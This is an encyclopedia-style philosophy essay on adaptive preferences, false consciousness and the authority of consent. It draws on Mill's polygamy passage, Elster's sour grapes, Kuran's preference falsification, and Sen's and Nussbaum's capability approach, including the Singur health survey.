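# Adaptive preferences, false consciousness and the authority of expressed consent

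## What does it mean to take consent at face value, and why might one not?

People sometimes want, accept or defend arrangements that harm them, apparently because poverty, oppression or propaganda taught them to. Philosophers and social theorists study such cases mainly under the names adaptive preferences, false consciousness and internalised oppression. The literature runs from nineteenth-century liberalism and Marxism through development economics to present-day feminist philosophy. Most of it raises the practical question of how much authority a person's expressed consent has if the conditions they live under shaped what they want.

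John Stuart Mill discussed an early case in *On Liberty* (1859). The Mormons had settled in a remote American desert and practised polygamy there, and many people in Britain said openly that it would be right to send an expedition against them. Mill loathed polygamy, which he called "a mere riveting of the chains of one half of the community", but he wrote that the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as women enter any other kind. Custom everywhere taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so he found it understandable if many preferred being one of several wives to not marrying at all. He concluded that outsiders could send missionaries but had no right to end the practice by force.

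In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) counts this as a rare failure on Mill's part. He objects that Mill treats the women's willingness as settling whether a state may step in, without asking how their will was formed. This is a little harsh, since the passage in *On Liberty* concerns force by communities thousands of miles away and requires that anyone dissatisfied be perfectly free to leave and that the sufferers not have asked for outside help. Enoch also offers kinder readings in his notes. Perhaps Mill meant that ordinary Christian marriage was not much better, or that a plural marriage really was the best option open to many of these women. But Mill's conditions protect less than they seem to, because a woman who has learned from childhood that marriage is the one thing needful will probably neither leave nor call for help, and observers will then read her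 silence as contentment. Mill relies on the women's consent even though he himself describes the influence that makes it doubtful.

Taking consent at face value means accepting a person's yes as sufficient, without examining the conditions that produced the wish behind it. Most of the time this is plainly right. But oppressed people sometimes consent to their own oppression, and their consent hardly shows that the oppression is harmless. Enoch remarks that it sometimes shows how deep the oppression goes.

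### The power to permit

Moral philosophers call consent a normative power, meaning an ability to change, by an act of will, what other people may or must do. Promising is another, since a promise creates a new duty. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote, in a much-quoted line that Enoch repeats, that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". A dinner guest and a trespasser may enter a house in the same way, but the guest has the owner's consent.

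Consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Suppose that boxing damages boxers so badly that it remains wrong even though both agreed to fight. Enoch (2024) points out in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that a punch in the ring is still a much lesser wrong than a punch thrown at an unsuspecting stranger, because the boxers agreed to fight. So someone who doubts a person's consent need not hold that it counts for nothing.

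Enoch argues that people should have this power because a life is better for being autonomous, meaning that the person is to a considerable extent the author of their own story, and nobody could live such a life without the power to consent. If a person's yes or no made no moral difference to who may have sex with them, they would not be the author of that part of their life. Nor would they really own anything if their consent made no difference to what others may do with their belongings. Enoch admits that this explanation is close to what it explains. There are also plainer reasons to let people permit things, such as the benefits of trade, but those depend on circumstances.

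"Autonomy" here covers both nonalienation, which is living by commitments that are one's own, and sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter that concerns oneself. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates the two with an example. His daughter, worried about his health, holds on to the salt at dinner. He explains that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his sovereignty, because the salt in his dinner is his to decide about. But she does not affect his nonalienation, because none of his deep commitments depends on the salt.

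Nonalienation can also be at stake when sovereignty hardly is. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, but she is a devout Christian Scientist who would refuse it if she were awake. She can't have the final say, so sovereignty is hardly at stake, but a transfusion would go against the commitments she lives by. For Enoch, this explains why it sometimes matters what a person *would* have agreed to. A guess about their hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty, because a power that nobody has used has no effect, much as a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal.

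Distinguishing sovereignty from nonalienation makes it easier to say what is wrong in Mill's case, if anything is. A woman who agrees to become a third wife has made the final decision about her marriage, so her sovereignty is intact, and disregarding her answer would violate it. But she may lack nonalienation, because the commitments she acts on may not be hers in the sense that makes acting on them valuable. Enoch thinks they are not hers if injustice towards her shaped them, though this is only one of several proposed tests. He insists that even then, the defect in her consent is not by itself a reason to interfere.

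### Coercion, ignorance and pretence

If a guest uses threats to make a host offer him an ornament, it is wrong for the guest to take it. Now suppose the guest made no threat, but the host's family punished the host whenever he sought anything for his own enjoyment, and he grew up always wanting others to have what they want. Richard Pettigrew, in the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), judges that taking the ornament is still wrong, though surely less wrong than after a threat. Such cases are odd because the preference itself seems fine. The host really has it and endorses it on reflection, and generosity is often admirable. If something is wrong, it must be how he came to have the preference. People also say yes when their consent is defective in more familiar ways, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish those defects from this one.

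Coercion is the clearest of them. A robber acquires no right to a wallet, even if the victim hands it over promptly. According to Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting under Coercion*, everyone agrees that consent is invalid when the person who makes the threat also receives the consent. But the robber doesn't change the victim's preferences. The victim would rather give up a wallet than take a beating, and would have said the same the day before. Enoch makes this point about a man who pays a thug to avoid violence, arguing that the threat makes the man's preference relevant but does not shape it. The generous host's upbringing, by contrast, shaped the preference itself.

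Plain ignorance also does not affect a person's deeper wants. In an example that Enoch adapts from Mill, someone steps towards a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. She wants to cross and does not want to fall, so she will change her plans once she hears about the bridge. Other false beliefs are harder to classify. Enoch describes a low-income Walmart employee who believes that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college and probably nobody will, and who makes his political choices accordingly. He is mistaken about the facts, as the walker is, but unlike her he lives in an unjust social order that, as Enoch sees it, spends resources on spreading the error. His ignorance starts to become false consciousness, even if his underlying wants are ordinary.

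People sometimes say yes when they privately mean no. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which he defines in *Private Truths, Public Lies* as choosing to express a public preference that differs from one's private preference (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). In *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), Kuran models what happens when people vote in the open. Each person weighs their private preference (what they would express in a secret ballot), the social pressure on them, and the satisfaction they get from integrity. They misreport their preference when they gain more than they lose by doing so, and a policy that few people favour in private can therefore win strong public support. Kuran later applied the idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). By hiding their dislike of their governments, people there misled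 everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed, so the revolutions of 1989 surprised even their participants.

A secret ballot would expose preference falsification, but it would reveal nothing about a woman who marks the same box in private. A falsified preference may also become a sincere one. Pettigrew suggests that someone who faces punishment for having the wrong preferences may come to hold the required ones as a form of self-preservation, because a person who sincerely holds them will not slip up.

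### Accepting one thing rather than another

Choosing the best of several bad options is easily mistaken for having a shaped preference, more so than any other case. A woman might prefer marriage as a third wife to life as an unmarried woman in the same community, with the stigma that brings, but prefer life in a more equal society to both. If the more equal society is out of reach, she accepts the marriage. This raises the question of what she has consented to.

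Enoch argues that consent is contrastive, meaning that a person always consents to one thing rather than another. He models this on preference. Someone who phones the dentist prefers going to the dentist to continuing to have toothache, but not to never having had the toothache. Similarly, the woman has accepted A rather than B but has never accepted A rather than C, so her wedding is not evidence that the absence of C is all right with her.

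Enoch argues that which contrast matters for the validity of someone's consent depends on what the person was already entitled to, and from whom. Suppose a man hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened him. He owes the bodyguard the fee, because he agreed to pay rather than go unprotected and the bodyguard did not already owe him freedom from the threat. But if he sues the thug to recover the money, the thug cannot reply that he consented to spend it. He was entitled to have the thug leave him safe without his having to pay for it, and he never agreed to give that up. If the bodyguard turns out to be working with the thug, the bodyguard loses his claim to the fee too. Bajaj and Tomlin defend what they call a partial validity account, on which consent given under a third party's threat is not fully valid.

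The same reasoning applies to sweatshops. Enoch argues that some workers validly consent to terrible conditions rather than unemployment, but not rather than a somewhat more just international economy. How far a customer abroad can rely on their consent depends partly on whether the workers have a claim against that customer for something better, and the more complicit the customer is in the system, the less their consent excuses the customer. A husband in the polygamous community is in a similar position. His wife's consent may count for something between the two of them, but the more he helps to keep C closed to her, the less he can use her consent as an excuse.

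None of this requires that anyone's preferences have been distorted. A woman who chooses A because C is unavailable knows what she wants, and would choose C if she could. Enoch even finds some of the value of authorship in actively choosing the least bad option rather than merely ending up with it. Her preference is adaptive in the relevant sense only if she would choose A even with C on offer, and only because C had never been available before. Women in both situations say yes and marry, so they look the same from outside. It can be very hard to find out which situation a woman is in, and Enoch warns that the inquiry needed might itself be morally unacceptable.

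### Three overlapping names

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because the favoured option is available and a better one is not, or seems not to be. False consciousness occurs when people's place in an unjust social order distorts their understanding of their own interests or motives, and this distortion helps to sustain that order. Internalised oppression occurs when members of an oppressed group adopt, as their own standards, the norms that oppress them.

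Pettigrew treats "false consciousness", "adaptive preferences" and "deformed desires" as different fields' names for the same cases, which is often fair. All three could fit a woman Enoch discusses, who lives in a highly conservative society and goes short of food so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may prefer this because a more equal household was never available to her, she may misjudge her own interests, and she may judge herself by the norm that keeps her hungry.

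Adaptive preferences and false consciousness do not always occur together. An adaptive preference can form without injustice, as when people come to prefer their second-choice career after discovering that they lack the talent for their first. The Walmart employee misunderstands his situation, but Enoch is unsure whether anything about him is adaptive.

Internalised oppression complicates the obvious remedy of asking people whether, on reflection, they stand by what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists two kinds of conditions that theories of autonomy commonly impose: competency conditions, which concern capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether a person's desires are their own. The most influential theories judge authenticity by whether the person endorses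 those desires on reflection. But critics in the same entry object that oppression can distort reflective judgments as thoroughly as the desires under review. A woman who judges her own appetite by the rule that her husband should be fed first will think it over carefully and approve of having gone without.

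## What is a sour-grapes preference, and is anything wrong with it?

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and walks away calling them sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1982), used the fable to challenge utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since it doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it cannot get them, so its lack of interest hardly justifies keeping them from it. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive. He reworked the essay as a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

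Suppose that eating the grapes is worth 10 to the fox and leaving without them is worth 2. Keeping the fox out then leaves it 8 points worse off. Once it has adapted, it values the grapes at 1 and leaving without them at 3, with the extra point coming from relief at no longer wanting them. Keeping it out no longer makes it worse off, because it would leave the grapes alone even if it could reach them. If someone had fenced the vineyard, the fence would have caused the valuation that a utilitarian would then cite to justify it.

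### Relief from frustration

Wanting many things one cannot possibly have is hard to live with. Elster proposes that something like a drive sometimes relieves this tension by changing what people want, without their intending or noticing it. He compares the process to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people ease the discomfort of a mental conflict by changing an attitude. As evidence that drives can change wants in this way, he mentions the opposite habit, which nobody would choose, of preferring London whenever one is in Paris and Paris whenever one is in London.

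Character planning has a similar result but a different cause. A person notices that they are frustrated, understands why, and deliberately sets out to change what they want, as the Stoics and Buddhists advised. Elster thinks the outcomes also tend to differ. A man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or he may cultivate his wife's good points. Planning usually takes the second form, while adaptation usually involves disparaging what is out of reach and tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting even less than they could get.

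A Stoic fox might therefore keep valuing the grapes at 10 but raise the value of leaving without them to 12. In both cases leaving is 2 points ahead. The economist Philippe Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, points out that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, which makes it hard to express the difference between lowering the value of one option and raising the value of another. He thinks the observation may well be accurate, but that it needs a richer psychology than the economic tools Elster prefers. Elster says that in general one can tell the two apart only by looking at how the want formed.

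Learning can also change what people want. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have found out what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster suggests imagining that he is sent back. If he had learned something, he would still prefer the city, but if he had merely adapted, his preference would change again with his surroundings. Elster admits that this test is only a rough guide, because preferences formed by addiction can also be irreversible, and addiction is not a kind of learning.

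In precommitment, a person deliberately removes some of their own options. For example, some people marry partly so that they can't leave each other on a whim. They restrict their options because they already want to stay together, whereas an adaptive preference forms because a person's options are restricted. Precommitment can turn into adaptation, since a couple who married to stay together may eventually want to stay only because they are married.

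Manipulation requires someone else who sets out to instil the want. Following the historian Paul Veyne, Elster doubts that rulers can often do this on purpose. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he thinks the subjects become content because they could not bear constant frustration. If he is right, an unjust order can benefit from adaptive preferences that nobody designed.

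Wishful thinking distorts how a person sees the situation, while adaptation changes how they value it. Someone who misses a promotion may wishfully think that his superiors fear his ability, or he may adapt by deciding that the top job is not worth having. The fox is an awkward example of adaptation, since it seems just to have a false belief about the grapes. Enoch thinks it still counts, because the fox had no new evidence about how the grapes taste, and their being out of reach gave it at most a reason to *hope* that they were sour.

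### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster says he cannot define an autonomous want, but he thinks he can rule out adaptation in some cases. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that they are also free not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. The condition does not require that they be free to *want* otherwise, which would be far harder to satisfy, since few people can give up a love or an ambition at will.

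Suppose a woman grew up in a place where wives always obeyed their husbands. She moves to a city where she could live differently, knows that she could, and still wants the old arrangement. By Elster's condition, her want is not adaptive. But this follows only if adaptive preferences disappear once other options open up. Elster does believe that they are reversible, but if some become permanent, a person's freedom today does not show how their wants formed twenty years ago. He ends the essay by arguing that ethics needs history, and he cites Aristotle's view that in judging an action we may have to ask whether the person had a choice at some earlier stage. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a test of present freedom. Meeting the condition is some evidence that a preference is not adaptive, but it does not prove it.

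Failing the condition doesn't prove much either. In a country where worship is compulsory, a devout person may want to worship and would do so even if it were optional. Elster allows for this, and claims only that people with few options are more likely to have adapted their preferences to them, and that someone who still wants many things they can't have probably doesn't tend to adapt their preferences much.

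Elster also offers a more formal test. Write x P₁ y if a person strictly prefers x to y when choosing from one set of options, and x P₂ y if they do so when choosing from another. For autonomous preferences, there should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A preference may fade into indifference when the options change, but a complete reversal suggests that something other than judgement caused it. The fox may lose interest in grapes, but that gives it no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if it used to prefer raspberries. Another of Elster's examples is a man who, while free, would rather be a civilian than a concentration camp prisoner, and a prisoner rather than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than a free civilian.

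### Satisfaction against autonomy

Elster's most ambitious example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He imagines three societies: pre-industrial Britain (x), industrial Britain as it was (y), and an industrial Britain that shared the benefits more widely (z). The following numbers for people's total satisfaction are invented, but they fit his assumptions.

| | Pre-industrial (x) | Industrial (y) | Fairer industrial (z) |
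|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| By industrial wants | 3 | 7 | 12 |

In Elster's example, people before industrialisation live in the best of three possible worlds by their own standards and have 10 units of satisfaction. Afterwards they have 7 and wish for 12, but they would be miserable if they had to go back. A utilitarian who works only with rankings cannot say whether the change was good, because people preferred the old world before the change and prefer the new one after it. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must regret the change, because 10 is more than 7. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks the old contentment was partly adaptive, and he denies that even the smallest loss of welfare must always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He says that we don't want to solve social problems with tranquillisers, and that we shouldn't want people to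 tranquillise themselves by adapting.

This argument works against anyone who counts only satisfaction, provided one agrees that autonomy has some weight of its own. It does not show that the old wants were adaptive, because the numbers could look the same if industrialisation had merely inflated people's hopes. A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common, and the sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive expectations. Elster suggests that soldiers there may instead have stopped adapting to poor prospects. He concedes that he cannot fully separate the two explanations and that this leaves a gap in his argument.

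Mongin found another difficulty, which the table shows. Pre-industrial wants rank x above y, and industrial wants reverse that ranking, which the formal test forbids. Yet Elster regards the change as a gain in autonomy, because people now want something beyond their reach. He can reply that he offered two separate signs of autonomy and did not expect both to appear every time. But the formal test has a deeper fault, which is that a reversal suggests something was wrong before or after the change without indicating which. If the old contentment was adaptive, people released from it *ought* to reverse some of their preferences.

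Mongin also asks how pre-industrial people could have ranked an industrial society they had never seen. Shoppers can value goods they can't afford, but it is less clear that anyone can value a whole way of life that is only a logical possibility. Standard utilitarianism avoids the problem because it only compares how well the old life satisfied the old wants with how well the new life satisfies the new ones. Elster's approach needs more information, and some of it may not exist. A woman who has never come across an equal household may have no settled view on whether she would like one.

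### The philosopher who wanted to compose

Enoch uses the case of a teenager with some talent for both music and philosophy to distinguish adapting from settling for second best. Her first choice is to compose great music, her second is philosophy and her third is law. She gradually realises that she is nowhere near good enough to be a great composer, so she becomes a philosopher. Whether her preference for philosophy is adaptive depends on what she prefers it to, as with the woman who accepts a polygamous marriage, though many writers would call it adaptive.

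Suppose someone values composing at 10, philosophy at 7 and law at 4. If composing becomes impossible for her, she picks philosophy over law. Her values haven't changed, so her choice isn't adaptive. It would be adaptive if the value she gives composing fell below philosophy, to 5, say, only because she couldn't have it. A fox that leaves the vineyard to look for other food but still thinks the grapes are sweet has not adapted. Enoch remarks that Elster was more careful about this distinction than many of his successors.

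It also matters why she values the career less. If she has learned that composers tend to be lonely or that most of them fail, the change may be sensible, just as the fox may sensibly decide that the grapes are not worth a dangerous climb. Both are responding to drawbacks, and real obstacles usually bring drawbacks, so pure cases of adaptive preference are harder to find than one might expect.

Contentment alone does not show that someone has a sour-grapes preference. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with permanent colostomies, who feel better than they had expected to but would still prefer life without a colostomy. Their feelings have adapted without changing their preference. So a survey finding that poor or oppressed people are fairly happy does not show that they prefer their lives to better ones.

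### Bad reasons and hidden causes

Normally a person who changes a preference has learned something about the thing itself. The would-be composer stops preferring music because wanting it makes her unhappy, though she has learned nothing new about music. Enoch compares her to someone who accepts a large sum of money to believe that the number of stars is even. The money might make the belief worth having, but it is not evidence about the stars. He concludes that adaptive preferences are often irrational in this one respect, but notes that philosophers disagree about whether such reasons are always of the wrong kind.

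This does not mean that she should have resisted the change. Her life may be much better if she stops pining for music, and for people living under oppression, coming to want the best available option may be a way to survive. Nor does it mean that the preference is any less her own. People can be sentimental or stubborn for poor reasons, and we still regard these traits as their own. Enoch seems right about this, so anyone who thinks adaptation undermines autonomy needs a different argument.

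Elster objected that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but he did not explain why an unnoticed cause should make a preference less autonomous. The philosopher Ben Colburn answers that adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation of the preference. In his view, people are autonomous to the extent that they have decided on their preferences for themselves, and covert influence makes them less so. Character planning is never covert, so it can even strengthen a person's autonomy.

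Enoch notes that causes we are unaware of help to shape many of our preferences, perhaps all of them, so unawareness alone can't be what is wrong with sour-grapes preferences. Colburn can reply that the word "necessarily", on a natural reading, limits the problem to preferences that wouldn't survive our learning what caused them. A woman may discover that she loves the sea because she grew up beside it, and go on loving it. But the fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour once it realised that it thought so only because they hung too high.

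This account fits the fox well but many people much less well. The philosopher may say openly that she came to prefer philosophy because music was closed to her, and be glad that she did. A wife who goes short of food may know that her upbringing taught her to feed her husband first. If they keep their preferences while knowing this, those preferences don't depend on their causes staying hidden, and Colburn would have to call them autonomous or find some other fault in them.

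### Wanting what one can have

The Stoics and Epicureans thought it wise to give up desires that the world is unlikely to satisfy. Hugh Breakey defends this view in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010). In what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, a person drops a desire because, in their situation, having the desire does not make them happy. He reserves "sour grapes" for people who go further and conclude that the thing is not worth wanting at all. A man who gets over a woman who left him has adapted sensibly, but if he decides that no one could have loved her, his reaction is sour grapes.

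Breakey's case rests largely on happiness. People who want what they can't have suffer disappointment, and often fear and stress beforehand. The wanting itself may be uncomfortable, and it competes with desires they could satisfy. The Stoic Epictetus held that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. But a servant who stops wanting higher wages does not become free to leave. Elster discusses Isaiah Berlin's related objection that if freedom meant being able to do whatever one wants, a ruler could free people by conditioning them to want less. Elster's own view is that a free person can do the things they *autonomously* want to do, which counts the Stoic who reshaped his own desires as free but not the victim of conditioning.

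Breakey thinks Elster draws the line between drive and deliberation too sharply. People who burn old photographs, or tell themselves to grow up, are consciously shaping their wants, even if they fall far short of a Stoic's discipline. That seems right, and it defends much everyday adaptation. However, Breakey also includes largely unconscious changes, which need a different defence.

Breakey draws on the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, so long as she could autonomously keep it. To show how little a preference's ugly origin may matter, Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and forbidding her to play would really harm her. Breakey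 adds that most people want to be happy, so they will usually endorse preferences that make them happier.

Amy's case shows that a preference can deserve respect despite its history, but not that endorsement makes a preference autonomous, since the hungry wife may endorse hers too. Bruckner grants that he has not settled how much reflection the test requires. If it requires too little, people will endorse preferences that contradict one another, but requiring full knowledge of every alternative is too demanding.

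Dale Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Comparing the examples supports him. The fox, the philosopher and the hungry wife may all want what they have because they could not get anything better. Yet the fox's mistake is believing something without evidence, and the philosopher may have made no mistake worth mentioning. The wife's case is troubling because she is malnourished and an unjust custom taught her to accept it. Adaptation does explain how the fox came by its belief, but the belief would be just as unfounded if the fox had picked it up from propaganda.

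Elster's original complaint still holds, because he objects to using the fox's indifference to justify keeping it from the grapes, and that objection does not depend on any flaw in the fox. Breakey reaches a similar position about politics. Suppose a woman with no decent jobs open to her comes to prefer staying at home. Her preference is a good reason for her to turn down a job and for other people to respect her refusal, but it is no reason for anyone to close decent jobs to her daughters, who may never have to make the same adjustment.

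## Why do capability theorists refuse to judge lives by satisfied preferences?

Governments and aid agencies have to decide who is badly off, and many economists think they should judge this by how happy people are or how far they get what they want. But a poor person who expects little may score well on these measures while still being hungry or overworked. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argues that people in lasting poverty may be used to inequality, unaware that anything could change, or resigned to fate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, because this saves them from constant disappointment.

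Suppose an agency can give extra food to one of two women. The first eats 1,500 calories a day, has never eaten more, and rates her life at 7 out of 10. The second eats 2,300, remembers eating better, and rates hers at 5. An agency that relies on the ratings will feed the second woman. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, would feed the first, because she is undernourished however she rates her life. It doesn't matter to him whether she once wanted more food and gave up, as the fox gave up on the grapes, or never thought of wanting it.

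Some anthropologists have doubted that "personal" welfare is a meaningful idea for a typical rural Indian woman. They observed that if asked about her own welfare, she would find the question unintelligible or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen replies that such perceptions vary and can change quickly when women take up politics or paid work. He adds that a woman who has no notion of her own interests, and cares greatly about her family's, has the attitude that sustains an unequal household. Hunger and illness are also bad for her whether or not anyone asks her about them. She may still put her family first as a matter of conviction. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from their agency, meaning their pursuit of whatever goals they have. A woman who goes hungry for her children may succeed as an agent while her well-being suffers.

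Population figures show some of what such a woman would not report. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. In the 1980s Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India had 93. Sen calculated that with the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. These figures suggest neglect on a scale that a survey of contentment could easily miss, although they do not show what anyone wanted.

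### The widows and widowers of Singur

Sen's best-known example comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out a health survey in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. He reported these figures in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985):

| Own description of health | Widowers | Widows |
|---|---|---|
| Ill or indifferent | 48.5% | 2.5% |
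| Indifferent | 45.6% | 0% |

Widows in India had, if anything, harder lives than widowers, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. Sen concludes that the widows had come to expect so little that they did not think poor health worth mentioning. One detail in the table supports this. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that almost equal shares called themselves ill, 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows. Nearly the whole gap lies in the vaguer category of "indifferent" health, where the answer depends most on what a person thinks is normal.

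But these percentages record answers, and a widow might have had several reasons for giving hers. She might have believed she was well, seen no point in complaining to a stranger, or thought it unseemly to complain. Only the first reason would mean that her view of her condition had adapted, and even then she might have wanted medicine as much as any widower did. So the figures are good evidence against relying on self-reports of health, but much weaker evidence that deprivation changes what people want.

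Sen's analysis of another survey from the same famine shows how much the results depend on who answers. Surveyors asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and the reported dead included more men than women. Relief workers were more suspicious of able-bodied men, so women made up a larger share of the people questioned. A married woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family because she has a husband, and this alone would inflate the count of dead men. More complete records suggested that the famine killed men and women in about their usual proportions.

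### What a person can do and be

Sen proposes to judge well-being by functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, or appearing in public without shame. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little, but only the first could eat more, so they differ in capability. The account can still include happiness by counting the ability to be happy as one capability among others.

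This leaves the problem of comparing, say, better health with less schooling. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, answers that even partial comparisons can guide policy. If one woman is worse nourished than another, less healthy and unable to read, we don't need exact weights to see that she is more deprived. He also thinks that economists left out a great deal of information about people's real advantages by concentrating on mental states.

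Sen still thinks a person's perception of their interests matters, because it affects what they get. He starts from John Nash's model of bargaining. In it, two people gain by cooperating but disagree over how to divide the gains. Each has a "breakdown position", or how well off they would be if cooperation failed. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over those positions. Suppose a couple have 10 units of food to share, and without cooperation he would have 3 and she would have 1. If w is her share and m is his, the solution maximises (w − 1)(m − 3), which gives her 4 and him 6. If paid work raised her breakdown position to 3, they would get 5 each.

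Now suppose that she values each unit her husband eats exactly as much as each unit she eats herself, and that the bargain follows what the couple *perceive* as their interests. Her perceived gain is then the same however they divide the food. Only his gain can still affect the product, so the formula gives him all 10 units. The example is extreme, but it shows why Sen distrusts such a woman's satisfaction. The arrangement fully satisfies her wants while starving her, and those wants are part of the reason for it.

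Sen adds that people tend to get more when others believe they contribute more. Zarina Bhatty found that most women making cheap cigarettes in Allahabad had more say over spending, and most said their families treated them better because they earned. The lace makers Maria Mies studied in Narsapur produced for the world market, but they worked at home and regarded the work as a pastime, so it did little to improve their position. Sen also finds that, across five regions of Africa and Asia, women's life expectancy relative to men's is mostly higher where more women work for pay. Northern Africa is an exception, with the lowest female employment but not the lowest relative life expectancy, and Sen draws no firm conclusion from so few cases.

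### Vasanti and the central capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a more detailed version of the approach in *Women and Human Development* (2000), partly from conversations with women in India. One of them was Vasanti, who was in her thirties and from Ahmedabad, and whose husband gambled, drank and beat her. He had a vasectomy because the local government paid men to have one, so she had no children to support her later in life. She stayed with him for years before going back to her family. Her brothers lent her money to earn a living by sewing, and she repaid them with a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association, an organisation of poor working women.

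According to Nussbaum, Vasanti had thought the beatings were painful and bad but part of a woman's lot, and did not see them as violating her rights. Nussbaum treats this as a mild case of adaptation. In a more extreme case, women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh had no electricity, teachers or buses, and did not regard this as bad because they had known nothing else.

Nussbaum uses such cases against subjective welfarism, her term for the view that all existing preferences count equally for political purposes. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls Platonism, that people's actual desires have no bearing on what is just. Many economists and philosophers take a middle position and count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and free from intimidation. Nussbaum considers this an improvement, but argues that nobody can specify the right conditions without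 relying on other values. For example, anyone who discounts preferences formed under a domineering husband already assumes that wives should not be subordinate.

She prefers to state the values openly. Her list contains ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including freedom from assault
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, or the ability to form and reflect on a plan of life
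- affiliation with others
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that her list of central capabilities includes things many women have not wanted. She limits the resulting paternalism by asking governments to provide capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. Someone who fasts for religious reasons goes without nourishment, but by choice if food is available.

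Nussbaum does not object to every preference that has adapted to circumstances. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird spares himself a lifetime of frustration. To distinguish him from Vasanti, she says, we need an account of how people are entitled to be treated. The child has no claim to fly, but Vasanti had a claim not to be beaten. Terlazzo (2014) notes in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum never says exactly which preferences are adaptive, and reconstructs the most plausible definition from her examples.

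Desire still helps Nussbaum justify her list of capabilities, but only in a supporting role. When people who are informed, unafraid and used to thinking of themselves as equals want the items on the list, she takes this as some evidence that the items matter, and thinks a society built around them is more likely to last. She observes that women who have learned to read or gained property of their own seldom want to go back. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because literacy and equal standing are already on the list and also help determine whose desires count as informed.

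### Did Vasanti want the wrong things?

H. E. Baber, who defends the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants, argues in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that most of Nussbaum's cases do not involve distorted wants. Vasanti did not want her husband to beat her. She accepted a package that included a home and beatings because the alternatives seemed worse, and she took a better one when it appeared. Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and did not protest, but protest would probably have achieved nothing. On Baber's reading, these women are badly off because so many of their preferences go unsatisfied, so their lives do not count against judging welfare by preferences.

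This seems right about Vasanti. She is like the woman who accepts a polygamous marriage only because a more equal society is out of reach. Nussbaum says only that her list *seems* to go against women's preferences about their own lives.

Baber's argument works less well for the women in Andhra Pradesh if they did not see their lack of teachers and buses as bad. She could reply that they would have preferred to have teachers and buses if anyone had offered them. That may be true, but an agency would then have to estimate how people would rank options they have never had, instead of going by what they choose or say they are content with. Mongin doubted that people can always rank such options. In practice the agency would probably begin by checking whether the women had schools, food and safety, much as Sen and Nussbaum recommend. The dispute matters more for how the women are described. Nussbaum's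 reading implies that something has gone wrong with their preferences, whereas Baber finds fault only with their circumstances.

### Who writes the list?

Sen has never endorsed a fixed list of capabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes his approach as deliberately under-theorised, because he wants evaluation to stay as open-minded as possible, and notes that this led Nussbaum to develop her own theory. Sen objects to a canonical list that theorists fix in advance without public discussion, but he accepts lists drawn up for a particular purpose, such as a study of poverty. Nussbaum answers that a theory of justice must specify which freedoms matter, since a factory owner's freedom to pollute is also a freedom, and that her list remains open to revision.

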